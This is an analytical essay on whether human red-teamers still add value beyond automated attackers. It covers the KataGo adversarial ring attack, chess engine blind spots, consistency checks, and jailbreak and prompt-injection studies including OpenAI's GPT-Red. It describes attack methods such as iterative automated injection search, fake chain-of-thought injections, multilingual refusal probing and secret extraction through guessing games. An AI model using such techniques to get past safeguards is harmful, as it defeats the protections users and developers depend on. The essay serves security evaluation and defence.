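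People tend to reuse the same tricks, which also makes repeated attempts less useful. Zahavy and colleagues found a similar effect with chess puzzles. A team of different players solved more puzzles than the team's best player did with repeated tries, at every team size and amount of search. By analogy, a second tester with a different approach may be worth more than extra attempts by the first. This supports including a person, provided that AI attackers resemble one another more than they resemble the person. A company might also get the variety it needs from several different AI attackers.

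When attempts take little effort, machines have an advantage in any case because they can make more of them. A person who succeeds in 2% of attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. A program that succeeds in 0.5% of attempts has about the same chance in 200. According to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI*, one attacking program played over a million games against the Go program KataGo to work out how to beat it.

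### How a weak player beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, an open-source program that learned by playing itself, searches ahead before each move. Programmers measure this search in visits. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It could run KataGo's neural network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's internal values. The researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and switched to a stronger one each time it was winning often enough.

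Their first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game under scoring rules that gave KataGo no credit for territory containing a few enemy stones. Most human players would have removed those stones as dead before counting. So even in a game with fixed rules, someone may have to decide whether a win exposes a fault worth pursuing. The researchers stopped the attack completely by barring KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. They then trained a new attacker.

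The new attacker found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, where one move can take more than an hour on a good home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

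The attacker is a poor Go player. *Human games*, a page of the project's game records, includes two games in which Tony Wang, a novice on the research team, beat the attacker by 65.5 and 36.5 points. The novice beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, who would beat the novice. A single rating scale can't account for these results, and neither can a formula that predicts an attacker's success from the capability gap.

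Kellin Pelrine, a highly ranked amateur on the team, studied the attacker's games and then carried out the plan without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a customised KataGo, then the strongest bot on a popular Go server. In the remaining game, Pelrine captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a top professional would almost never lose to anyone.

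Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, also beat KataGo, two games to one, in July 2026. But he started with a two-stone advantage and won the deciding game by steadily securing territory, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). KataGo had become stronger since Pelrine played it, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, knowing about one flaw seems to have helped Pelrine far more than the world's best general Go skill helped Shin.

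Pelrine also had more success than the attacker when using the plan against another program. Without retraining, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, while Pelrine won six out of nine. Nine games is a small sample, and the amount of search may have differed. But the result makes sense, because the attacker was still predicting KataGo's replies, while Pelrine understood why the trick worked.

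A machine found this weakness, and a person could then use it. Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* had described large-scale fights and certain unusual shapes as known weaknesses of Go programs. Michael Dennis, one of the researchers, had built a position that fooled KataGo, and this inspired the project. But a program's search was needed to turn these hints into a reliable way of winning.

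### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's training run began to include games that started from ring positions. They made up 0.08% of the games at first, and the share grew as online players found more configurations. By May 2023 the original attacker rarely won, and it lost all 50 games in one test. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits.

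*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others against newly trained attackers. One of the others was nine rounds of training in which an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to resist. The other was a new Go program that used a transformer instead of KataGo's usual type of neural network, which combines information from small areas of the board. The researchers wanted to see whether the usual type of network caused the vulnerability.

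| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long, thin ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | Ring around several small groups | 65,536 | 78% |

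All the attacks except the gift attack were variations on the ring. In the gift attack, the attacker gets KataGo to give away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops KataGo from taking one back. A person sees the ring attacks as the same trick and finds each about as easy to defend against, but KataGo's practice against one gave it little protection from the next.

The defences made attacks harder. The long, thin ring attack won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and in the nine-round experiment the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defences. Yet Tseng and colleagues could always train an attacker that won a good share of games, and a human expert could carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

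KataGo's record is a reason not to read much into GPT-5.6's resistance to replayed human attacks. KataGo had stopped losing to the original attacker shortly before a retrained version of that attacker started beating it again.

A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggested that KataGo might have either one or two bugs that training could remove, or so many errors that a new attacker would always find another. The later attacks suggest the second, although most of the errors belong to one family. David Wu, who created KataGo, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the program now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to misjudge. He still considers the problem unsolved because the features of a fight can combine in far more ways than anyone can add to the training games. He notes that people usually grasp the idea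 from a few examples.

Better networks may help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a design that combines the two types of network and found that it recognised rings better. The KataGo project moved to transformers in August and September 2026 because they are stronger and more efficient. But Tseng and colleagues' transformer also lost to the ring attack, so switching to transformers alone is not a good reason to think the weakness has gone.

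Adam Gleave, who worked on both sets of attacks, told Scientific American in *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024) that if researchers couldn't solve the problem in a domain as simple as Go, there was little prospect of soon fixing jailbreaks in chatbots. The comparison is reasonable but leaves out some of a chatbot owner's advantages. KataGo must make a move, whereas a chatbot can refuse to discuss a topic, a second model can check its answers, and the owner can ban a suspicious user. GPT-5.6's training also partly protected it against kinds of attack it had not been trained on. The Go results are good evidence that an attacker who can keep adapting will usually find something, but weaker evidence that defenders will make no progress.

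### Positions that fool chess engines

In chess, people found many of the engines' blind spots themselves. Zahavy and colleagues tested AlphaZero on 53 positions that people had composed or collected because engines misjudge them. In one, by the physicist Roger Penrose, White can draw by keeping the king on white squares, but AlphaZero's search predicted a loss. A quickly trained version of AlphaZero solved less than 4% of the set, even with a million simulations per position. It solved 12% of a second set, made up of puzzles that take several moves, though people can solve most such puzzles.

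The researchers then let AlphaZero practise by playing itself from these positions, without showing it the solutions. It then solved 96% of the first set and 76% of the second. When they held back some of the first set from practice, it solved 88% of those. But when it practised on one Penrose position and they tested it on another, its solve rate was only 12%. AlphaZero could learn to handle these positions, but its ordinary games had not led it to them. The people who composed the puzzles could not beat the engine, and a red-teamer might likewise choose a useful objective without being able to write the best attack.

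Players have also used such weaknesses in real games. In 2008 Hikaru Nakamura, an American grandmaster, beat Rybka, then the top engine, by closing the position and offering sacrifices until the engine overreached. Zahavy and colleagues say that successes like this became rarer as engines improved. People can still compose positions that engines misjudge, but reaching one from the starting position is much harder, because the engine's own moves affect which positions arise. A red-teamer often has more freedom than a chess player, and can start a test from any strange situation the threat model allows.

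### Catching contradictions

A person who doesn't know the right answer can sometimes still prove that a machine is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) does this by looking for contradictions. If two chess positions are mirror images with the colours swapped, they are equally good for the side to move. An engine that evaluates them differently must be wrong about at least one, though the tester can't tell which.

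In general, the tester needs a relation *P* between inputs which guarantees a relation *Q* between the correct answers. A model *f* is consistent if, for all inputs,

*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⇒ *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …).

One counterexample is enough to prove that the model has made a mistake.

Fluri and colleagues checked for inconsistencies in Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any person, which rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the rating. Among 200,000 such positions, it changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In another type of failure, the engine recommended a move and then, after that move was played, lowered its estimate of the player's winning chances from 68% to zero. Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced the number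 of failures only three- to sevenfold.

People wrote these rules, but a program was better at finding positions that broke them. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many severe contradictions when they replaced random positions with an evolutionary search for increasingly severe contradictions.

The researchers also tested language models. When deciding whether to grant suspects bail, GPT-3.5-turbo changed a refusal to an approval in 78 of 1,560 cases after they made the suspect's criminal record worse. GPT-4 often gave contradictory forecasts. Asking it to consider each question together with its opposite cut serious contradictions between the two from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but serious contradictions between rewordings of a question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. These are old models, and newer ones are probably more consistent, but the forecasting result is a reason not to assume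 a model trained to pass one check will pass the others.

A red-teamer could use the same approach by asking a question about a dangerous chemical in English and in Welsh. If the model refuses in one language and gives full instructions in the other, the tester can tell that one response is wrong without knowing any chemistry. Consistency tests can therefore reveal errors that testers lack the expertise to find directly. But a model that gives the instructions in both languages also passes, so passing is weak evidence of safety. Fluri and colleagues expect contradictions to become so rare in stronger models that only a directed search will find them. The person would then supply the consistency rule for the search to test, and a capable model could suggest rules too.

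### Which lessons carry over

Opening preparation, which programs took over from chess players, is probably the best guide to what will happen to attack writing. Many jailbreaks and prompt injections with a fixed goal are similar work, because a program can follow a procedure and check the results. People will probably add less and less to these attacks, even while the targets keep failing, because AI attackers will find the same failures first.

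The chess results are a poor guide to rare failures. Tournament scores average over ordinary games, so a weakness that almost never comes up barely affects them. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases", which are what red-teamers look for. Gwern may well be right that people stopped being useful partners in ordinary Go within a year, but in 2023 someone who knew about the ring could still have saved KataGo from a defeat by warning it in time, like a chess player who recognises a fortress.

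That knowledge came from a machine, however, so the Go case shows only that a person or program can beat a target that is much stronger overall, not that people are better at finding rare failures. The chess puzzles are better evidence of what people can find for themselves, but their composers had decades to study a game that never changed. Red-teamers may have only weeks before a developer replaces the model.

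## Direct comparisons of human and automated attackers

Four studies since 2024 have compared people with automated attackers on the same language models. People did far better in the earliest study, and OpenAI's GPT-Red did far better in the latest. Automated attackers improved a great deal over that period, but the two sides also had different access, numbers of attempts and incentives, so the results alone don't show how much of the reversal comes from that improvement.

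### Conversations against single messages

In 2024 Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, had experienced red-teamers attack four defences that had held up well against automated attacks. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, by Li, Han and colleagues, describes the procedure. All four defences protected the same small open model, Llama 3 8B, and the attackers tried to make it answer 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. One person had up to 30 minutes for each request. If that person got only part of a harmful answer, a second person started again without seeing the earlier attempt. Another person could also try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success.

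The researchers also ran six automated attacks against three of the defences. The rates below are shares of requests, and the last column counts a request as broken if any of the six attacks worked.

| Defence | People | Best automated attack | Any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR, which alters the model's internal representations | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT, which trains the model against disturbances to those representations | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
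| DERTA, which trains the model on its outputs | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |

People also broke the fourth defence, Cygnet, on 70.4% of requests. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, though their test differed somewhat from Scale's.

The people could hold a conversation, but each automated attack had to work in a single message. Crescendo, which works over several turns, would have been a better comparison, but its code was not yet public. The study therefore can't separate the advantage of being human from the advantage of having a conversation. Two of the six programs also had an advantage over the people, because they could read the model's internal weights, which nobody can do through a chat window.

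The results were still useful to developers at the time because they showed that ranking defences by automated attacks could give the wrong order for human attackers. Cygnet had looked more secure than RR against automated attacks, but people broke it more often.

### People who wrote programs

Mulla, Pearce and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They analysed records from Crucible, a public website where users try to make protected models reveal a hidden string of text. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. Automated attackers succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual attackers 47.6%.

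These percentages count pairs of one user and one challenge, however many attempts the user needed. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. The automated attackers were people who wrote or ran a program to send their attempts, so the comparison is between people who used programs and people who typed everything themselves. In 187 of the 347 pairs that involved automation, the user also attempted the challenge manually.

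The programmers don't seem to have picked easier challenges. Weighting the manual success rate on each challenge by how often people automated that challenge gives an average of about 48%, almost the same as the overall manual rate.

Skill and persistence are harder to rule out. Someone who writes an attack program probably knows more about language models than the average visitor and is probably more persistent. Programs also made many more attempts. Mulla and colleagues report averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. The higher figure can't be right for all 868 automated sessions, because their attempts would then add up to about 410,000, nearly twice the total for the whole site. Subtracting the manual attempts from the site's total and dividing the rest among the automated sessions still gives about 72 attempts each, nine times as many as in a manual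 session.

The researchers also had to infer which attackers were using a program, mainly from the number and timing of requests. They labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a classifier and language models to label the rest. Someone who solved a challenge with a short, quick program could easily have counted as a manual attacker.

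Two cases from the site show each approach's strengths. One user's program got a model to reveal the contents of a protected database table on its 614th attempt, after small changes to the wording that few people would have had the patience to make by hand. Another user, working manually, got a secret in 12 attempts by turning the request into a guessing game. Successful manual attackers were typically about five times as fast as successful automated ones, but partly because people don't usually write programs for challenges they can solve in a few minutes.

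### A crowd against one search program

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues made a closer comparison in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). They attacked 12 defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. They tested some of the defences with both an automated search and a public contest, so the two can be compared on 29 scenarios. Each scenario combined a defence, a model and a simulated office task in which the attacker could plant text for the model to read.

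The search program used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write new injections based on earlier ones. A second model scored each result from 1 to 10, and the program kept a varied collection of the most promising attempts for the next round. It could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. More than 500 people competed in the contest for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the target's reasoning and actions as it responded, but they didn't know its name or whether it had a defence.

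At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 20 (69%). Only people succeeded in the other nine.

But this compares hundreds of people with one run of one program. Nasr and colleagues found that results varied a lot between runs and expected several independent runs to do much better. If each run had an independent 69% chance of breaking each scenario, two runs would together break about 90% of scenarios and three would break about 97%. Real gains would be smaller, since some scenarios are harder than others. Restarting would probably still help more than running for longer, because most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

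Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in about 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the program beat the other two people. An automated attacker in late 2025 was therefore roughly as good as a strong individual but much worse than a crowd. Unlike the program, though, the three people may not have tried equally hard in every scenario.

### The competition that supplied the human results

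The human results compared with GPT-Red's come from Gray Swan's injection competition in late 2025. In that competition, 464 people attacked 13 models, and no automated attacker took part.

A few contestants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. In four of the five groups they found, a single person had written all the attacks. The largest group worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and against nine models. An average over all contestants therefore gives little idea of what the best could do.

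More capable models were not reliably harder to break. The correlation between a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and the success rate against it was −0.31. With only 13 models, the true relationship could be fairly strong or absent, so the result neither supports nor refutes the forecast that people will fail as the capability gap grows. Training did make a visible difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

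### How GPT-Red learned to attack

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Wallace and colleagues gave it a computer terminal and a tool for testing attacks on the target. GPT-Red writes an attack in a file and sends it to the tool, which puts the attack in its assigned place and runs the target. The tool returns what the target did, along with feedback from judge models. It can also return the probabilities the target assigned to each piece of text, which may help GPT-Red identify failed attacks that came close to working.

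GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again, or write a program that tests many versions at once. In one task it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possible digits. Wallace and colleagues tested this setup with a model that had no special training in attacking. Refining one attack over a series of queries worked better than using the same number of queries on independent attempts, especially with many queries.

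The training method is self-play, in which the attacker and several defenders improve by playing against each other. Each round goes as follows:

1. The training program sets up a task, a defender and a goal, then tells GPT-Red what a realistic attacker would know.
2. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the defender and submits one. The trial attacks don't count.
3. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules.
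4. The program inserts a valid attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes the task.
6. The training program adjusts both models to make the rewarded behaviour more likely.

As a defender learns to resist an attack, that attack stops earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find another. In smaller experiments, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new attack and dropped when the defender learned to resist it. Attackers trained against fixed defenders learned narrower skills and did worse against unfamiliar models.

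OpenAI used about as much computing power for this stage of GPT-Red's training as for the same stage of training its main GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. The extra training made a clear difference in a test with ten data-theft scenarios. GPT-5.5, using the same tools, kept up with GPT-Red on the easy scenarios but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red succeeded in harder ones.

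### What the 13% measures

According to OpenAI's announcement of the work by Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios on OpenAI's replica of the competition, and people succeeded in 13%. The accompanying paper describes the same comparison in terms of average attack success rate, though its chart caption refers to scenarios.

The share of GPT-Red's attacks that work is probably also the share of scenarios it breaks, because it submits one final attack per scenario. The two shares could be very different for people, because many contestants attacked each scenario many times.

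The 13% does not match either of the usual human rates from the original competition. It is too high to be the success rate per attempt, which was at most 8.5% against any model. It also looks too low to be the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded. That share was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5, at 35%, so it was at least 35% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI's replica would have to be much harder than the original to reduce it to 13%.

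One possible explanation is that OpenAI counted only the attacks that contestants submitted for judging, 12.8% of which succeeded across all the models. Another is that OpenAI reran a collection of human attacks on GPT-5.1, including some written for other models. There is some support for this in the paper, where Wallace and colleagues describe replacing the human attacks in scenarios with GPT-Red's. But according to the announcement, people attacked GPT-5.1 themselves. On either explanation, 13% is the success rate of a typical human attack, and the contestants as a group could break many more scenarios than that.

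The fair comparison is between GPT-Red's 84% and the whole group's result, which is somewhere between 35% and 100%. GPT-Red may still be better than the group, but its lead could be much smaller than the published figures suggest, or disappear.

### Unequal conditions

The two sides also worked under different conditions.

| | People in the competition | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Ranged from beginners to experts | Very large training run against OpenAI's own models |
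| Choice of target | Free to switch between 13 models with hidden names | GPT-5.1 only |
| Choice of scenario | Free to skip any of them | Attacked the assigned scenarios |
| Feedback | The target's response, and a verdict on request | The target's actions and feedback from judge models |
| Incentive | A share of $40,000 in prizes | Rewards during training for every success |

The number of attempts matters most. The average contestant made about 585, little more than one for each combination of model and scenario, while GPT-Red could refine its attack on each scenario over many queries before submitting it. Contestants also had less time with GPT-5.1 than with most other models, because the organisers added it only for the last part of the competition. The prizes came to about $86 per contestant, so most people had little financial reason to spend days on one difficult scenario.

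The target's settings may have differed too. The competition ran GPT-5.1 with its reasoning turned off, and Wallace and colleagues do not say whether they did the same. Reasoning could make attacks harder or easier, since it might help the target recognise an attack but also give an attacker more to imitate.

These differences make the comparison a poor test of whether an AI attacker is more skilled than a person with equal resources. They matter less to a company deciding how to test a model. The company can give a program thousands of queries and have it attack every scenario, but it can't easily get 464 people to do the same. If the program finds more failures because it makes more attempts and doesn't lose focus from boredom as people do, the company still learns about those failures.

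In the same experiment, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human average when it wrote a single attack for each scenario, with no special training and no chance to query the target. It did considerably better once it could test its attacks on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. So GPT-Red's lead over people comes partly from access to the target and partly from training.

The study's worst finding for human attackers is probably that an untrained model could match people without seeing any responses. The typical contestant was not an expert, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 would match a professional. But a company that relies on many casual testers to write ordinary injections could probably get similar results from a general model.

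### Old attacks on a new model

The human attacks that failed when OpenAI replayed them against GPT-5.6 were months old, so the replay did not test what people could do against that model. The competition shows how misleading a replay can be. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against every model. Only 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5, including none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models. Yet people who attacked Claude Opus 4.5 directly had broken it in 13 of 37 scenarios. Attacks that worked on weak models were often too simple for strong ones, but the 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models.

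GPT-Red made new attacks on GPT-5.6, and less than 4% of them worked. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so it had learned to resist this attacker in particular. People who attack differently might do relatively well against such a model. To find out, OpenAI would have to let a new group of people attack GPT-5.6 directly and compare their success rate with GPT-Red's.

### How much people would add

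A company cannot tell from success rates alone whether it still needs human red-teamers, because their added value depends on how many of their successes the AI attacker missed. Suppose that people break 13 of 100 scenarios and GPT-Red breaks 84. People add nothing if GPT-Red also broke all 13, and they add 13 if it broke none of them, which is possible because it left 16 unbroken. If the two succeed independently, GPT-Red misses 16% of the scenarios that people break, so people add about two (0.16 × 13).

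Since the contestants as a group probably broke more than 13%, it is worth doing the same calculation for higher numbers.

| Scenarios people break, out of 100 | Least they can add to GPT-Red's 84 | If successes are independent | Most they can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0 | 2.1 | 13 |
| 35 | 0 | 5.6 | 16 |
| 60 | 0 | 9.6 | 16 |
| 90 | 6 | 14.4 | 16 |

Successes are unlikely to be independent, because a scenario that is easy for one attacker is usually easy for others. Suppose GPT-Red breaks all of the easier half of the scenarios and 68% of the harder half, while people break 24% and 2% respectively. The overall rates are still 84% and 13%, but for every 100 scenarios, people now add only about a third of a scenario to GPT-Red's total, instead of two.

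There is also some evidence that people and GPT-Red find similar attacks. The contestants' most successful tactic per attempt was the fake chain of thought, which GPT-Red also discovered during training. However, people might specialise in the scenarios where GPT-Red is weak, in which case they would add more than the calculation for independent successes suggests.

Neither the paper nor the announcement reports whether contestants broke the scenarios that GPT-Red missed. OpenAI could publish this with very little work, since a success rate of 84% on a set of 37 scenarios would leave only about six to check. In the October 2025 study, people broke every scenario the program missed, but that program was much weaker than GPT-Red and missed 31% of the scenarios.

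### How long a success takes a person

Human red-teamers may become too slow to be worth paying, even if they can still break a model. In Li and colleagues' study, they took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average to achieve a successful jailbreak, depending on the defence. These averages exclude time spent on requests they never broke, so they make strong defences look weaker than they were.

The time taken by successful attacks can hide differences in how hard defences are to break. Successes took 12.6 minutes against DERTA and 13.9 against RR, the two shortest times, but people failed on 12% of requests against DERTA and 48% against RR. If every failure took one person the full half hour, the total time per success was about 17 minutes against DERTA and 42 against RR.

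The difference was much larger when Scale's red-teamers tried to recover dangerous biological knowledge that developers had attempted to remove from a model. A successful submission took 20.5 minutes on average, but the team spent 240 hours in total and succeeded on 22 of 43 questions (51.2%), which is almost 11 hours of work per success. None of the red-teamers was an expert in the subject, and Li and colleagues suspect that specialists would have done better.

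Crucible's records have a similar problem. Users who solved a challenge took a median of 22 minutes, but on the hardest challenge the average time from first attempt to solution was more than 1,900 hours, or about 80 days. That average includes nights, holidays and any weeks when the user had given up, so it reflects persistence more than working time.

For prompt injection, the number of attempts is a rough substitute for hours as a measure of effort. In a competition that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in spring 2025, people made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded 62,000 times, or once in 29 attempts. In the late-2025 competition, they succeeded once in 31. These similar averages combine results from weak and strong models, and the scenarios changed between competitions. Success rates varied far more between models. People needed about 12 attempts per success against Gemini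 2.5 Pro and about 200 against Claude Opus 4.5.

These figures are not enough to establish a trend. That would require the same experts to attack successive models with the same goals and record the hours they spent on failed attempts. A company could then compare the cost of each additional human success with the cost of running its AI attacker for longer.

### The 2026 contests

Gray Swan has held its injection competition several more times in 2026. It also organised a larger contest, IPI Black, in which people attack complete AI agents as companies sell them, including the software around the model. It is more realistic than the earlier competitions, where the organisers built the agents' environment themselves. Reflection, an AI company and one of the sponsors, describes the contest in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) as lasting three weeks and offering large prizes.

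This is probably the $300,000 challenge that Gray Swan announced on 20 October 2026. Gray Swan's *Latest News* calls the prize pool the largest ever, and *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the money is for ways to jailbreak models from leading AI companies. The prize pool is seven and a half times that of the late-2025 competition, which should give skilled people a much better reason to keep working on a difficult target. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

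Tests of human attackers are more informative if an AI attacker gets the same targets, goals and rules. Companies already pay for both human and automated testing, but without comparing them this way. Reflection had Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, test its model Beam, with up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Single attempts seldom worked, but in several areas, including prompt injection, Shade eventually broke most of the scenarios. Reflection also bought 1,500 hours of human red-teaming from two other companies. The human testers attacked variants of a model that Reflection had used in training Beam, so even a full list of their successes would not show what they could have found in Beam that Shade missed.

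## Do people working with AI attackers beat AI attackers alone?

Testing people and AI attackers separately doesn't show how well they would do as a team. Suppose an AI attacker breaks 84 of 100 scenarios, and a person working alone breaks only one of the other 16. Pooling their results gives 85. But if the AI then varies the person's attack until it works in five more scenarios, the pair breaks 90, six more than the AI did alone.

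### A fair test

A fair test compares people alone, the AI alone, and both together on the same scenarios with the same budget. Equalizing the budget can reverse the result. Suppose one run of the AI attacker costs $4 per scenario and a tester costs $800 a day. Running the AI once on each of 100 scenarios costs $400 and breaks 60 of them. Adding a day of the tester's help raises the number broken to 66 and the total cost to $1,200. But for $1,200 the AI alone could attack every scenario three times, and if it then broke 68, the company would have done better without the tester.

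A fourth arm would also be useful, in which a second AI model takes the person's place, reading the first model's attempts and suggesting changes. If the two models did as well as a model working with a person, the benefit would come from any second opinion, human or AI.

The test also needs many scenarios. Suppose the team breaks five scenarios that the AI alone missed and fails in two that the AI alone broke. If the team and the AI alone were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 45% of the time. With five times as many scenarios and a split of 25 to 10, it would happen only about 2% of the time. The 37 scenarios that counted in Gray Swan's late-2025 competition would be too few to detect a modest human contribution.

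### Experiments in other kinds of work

Many experiments outside red-teaming have compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual scores. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the team's average score was 2.3 points lower than the one it was compared with.

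| Results included | Team compared with the better of the two alone (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person stronger than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI stronger than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Tasks that involve choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

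On average, the human-AI teams did worse than the better of the two partners working alone, but they beat the people working alone by 0.64. An experiment without an AI-only arm would have made most of these teams look successful.

One set of experiments in the collection shows the difference between stronger and weaker people. The AI was right 73% of the time in both of two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI would have done better without them. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust the AI. Chess players who overruled a stronger engine had the same problem.

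If this carries over to red-teaming, adding a person should make results worse once the AI attacker is clearly better. It may not carry over completely, for two reasons. First, the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied, so a bad human choice could replace a good one from the AI, whereas a red-teamer can usually try both their own attack and the AI's. Second, writing an attack is a creative task, and the average result for creative tasks was slightly positive, though it came from only 34 results and the true average could be zero. The comparison also slightly understates how well the teams did, because its baseline is the higher of two measured scores, which partly reflects luck. That can't explain much of the loss where the AI was far ahead.

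Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, repeats the exercise for generative AI, which produces text or images. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, and the teams again beat people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those the teams did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so there may be errors in the details. But the new collection found the same pattern as the old one, and the two hardly overlap.

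The 2026 analysis also found that teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 collection had only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to tell whether doing so helps. The 2026 finding is a correlation, and tasks that are easy to divide may differ from other tasks in ways that also affect how well teams do.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) think the 2024 result is too pessimistic because the participants had little chance to learn. In a typical study, people did about 30 tasks in a single session without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with that feedback. When the AI explained its advice, teams that got feedback scored 0.30 above the better partner working alone,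 and teams that didn't scored 0.31 below. The 0.30 estimate is based on 24 results, and the true effect could easily be zero. None of the studies varied feedback on purpose.

Red-teamers see the target's response to every attack, but they don't normally see what the AI would have found if they had left it alone. A tester could spend months redirecting an AI attacker, notice every success that followed, and never learn that the redirections were preventing more successes than they produced.

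In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), one clear exception to the average, people working with GPT-4o answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o did alone. People did better with the AI's help even on questions it couldn't solve by itself. But GPT-4o's large lead over a much weaker model shrank once both had human partners. A human partner seems to make up for some of what a model lacks, so the partner has less to contribute as the model improves.

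### Three ways to share an attack

In the first way of working together, a person supplies an attack and the AI looks for variations. MIT Technology Review reported in July 2026 that OpenAI uses GPT-Red this way, asking it to find all the variations of an attack that people came up with. Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, told the magazine that it is extremely persistent in pursuing an attack it has discovered, and better than a human tester at finding exactly what works.

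That division of labor suits what each side seems to be good at. It also takes little human effort, because one idea can work in many scenarios, as some did in the late-2025 competition. But OpenAI hasn't published how many more scenarios GPT-Red could break with human suggestions.

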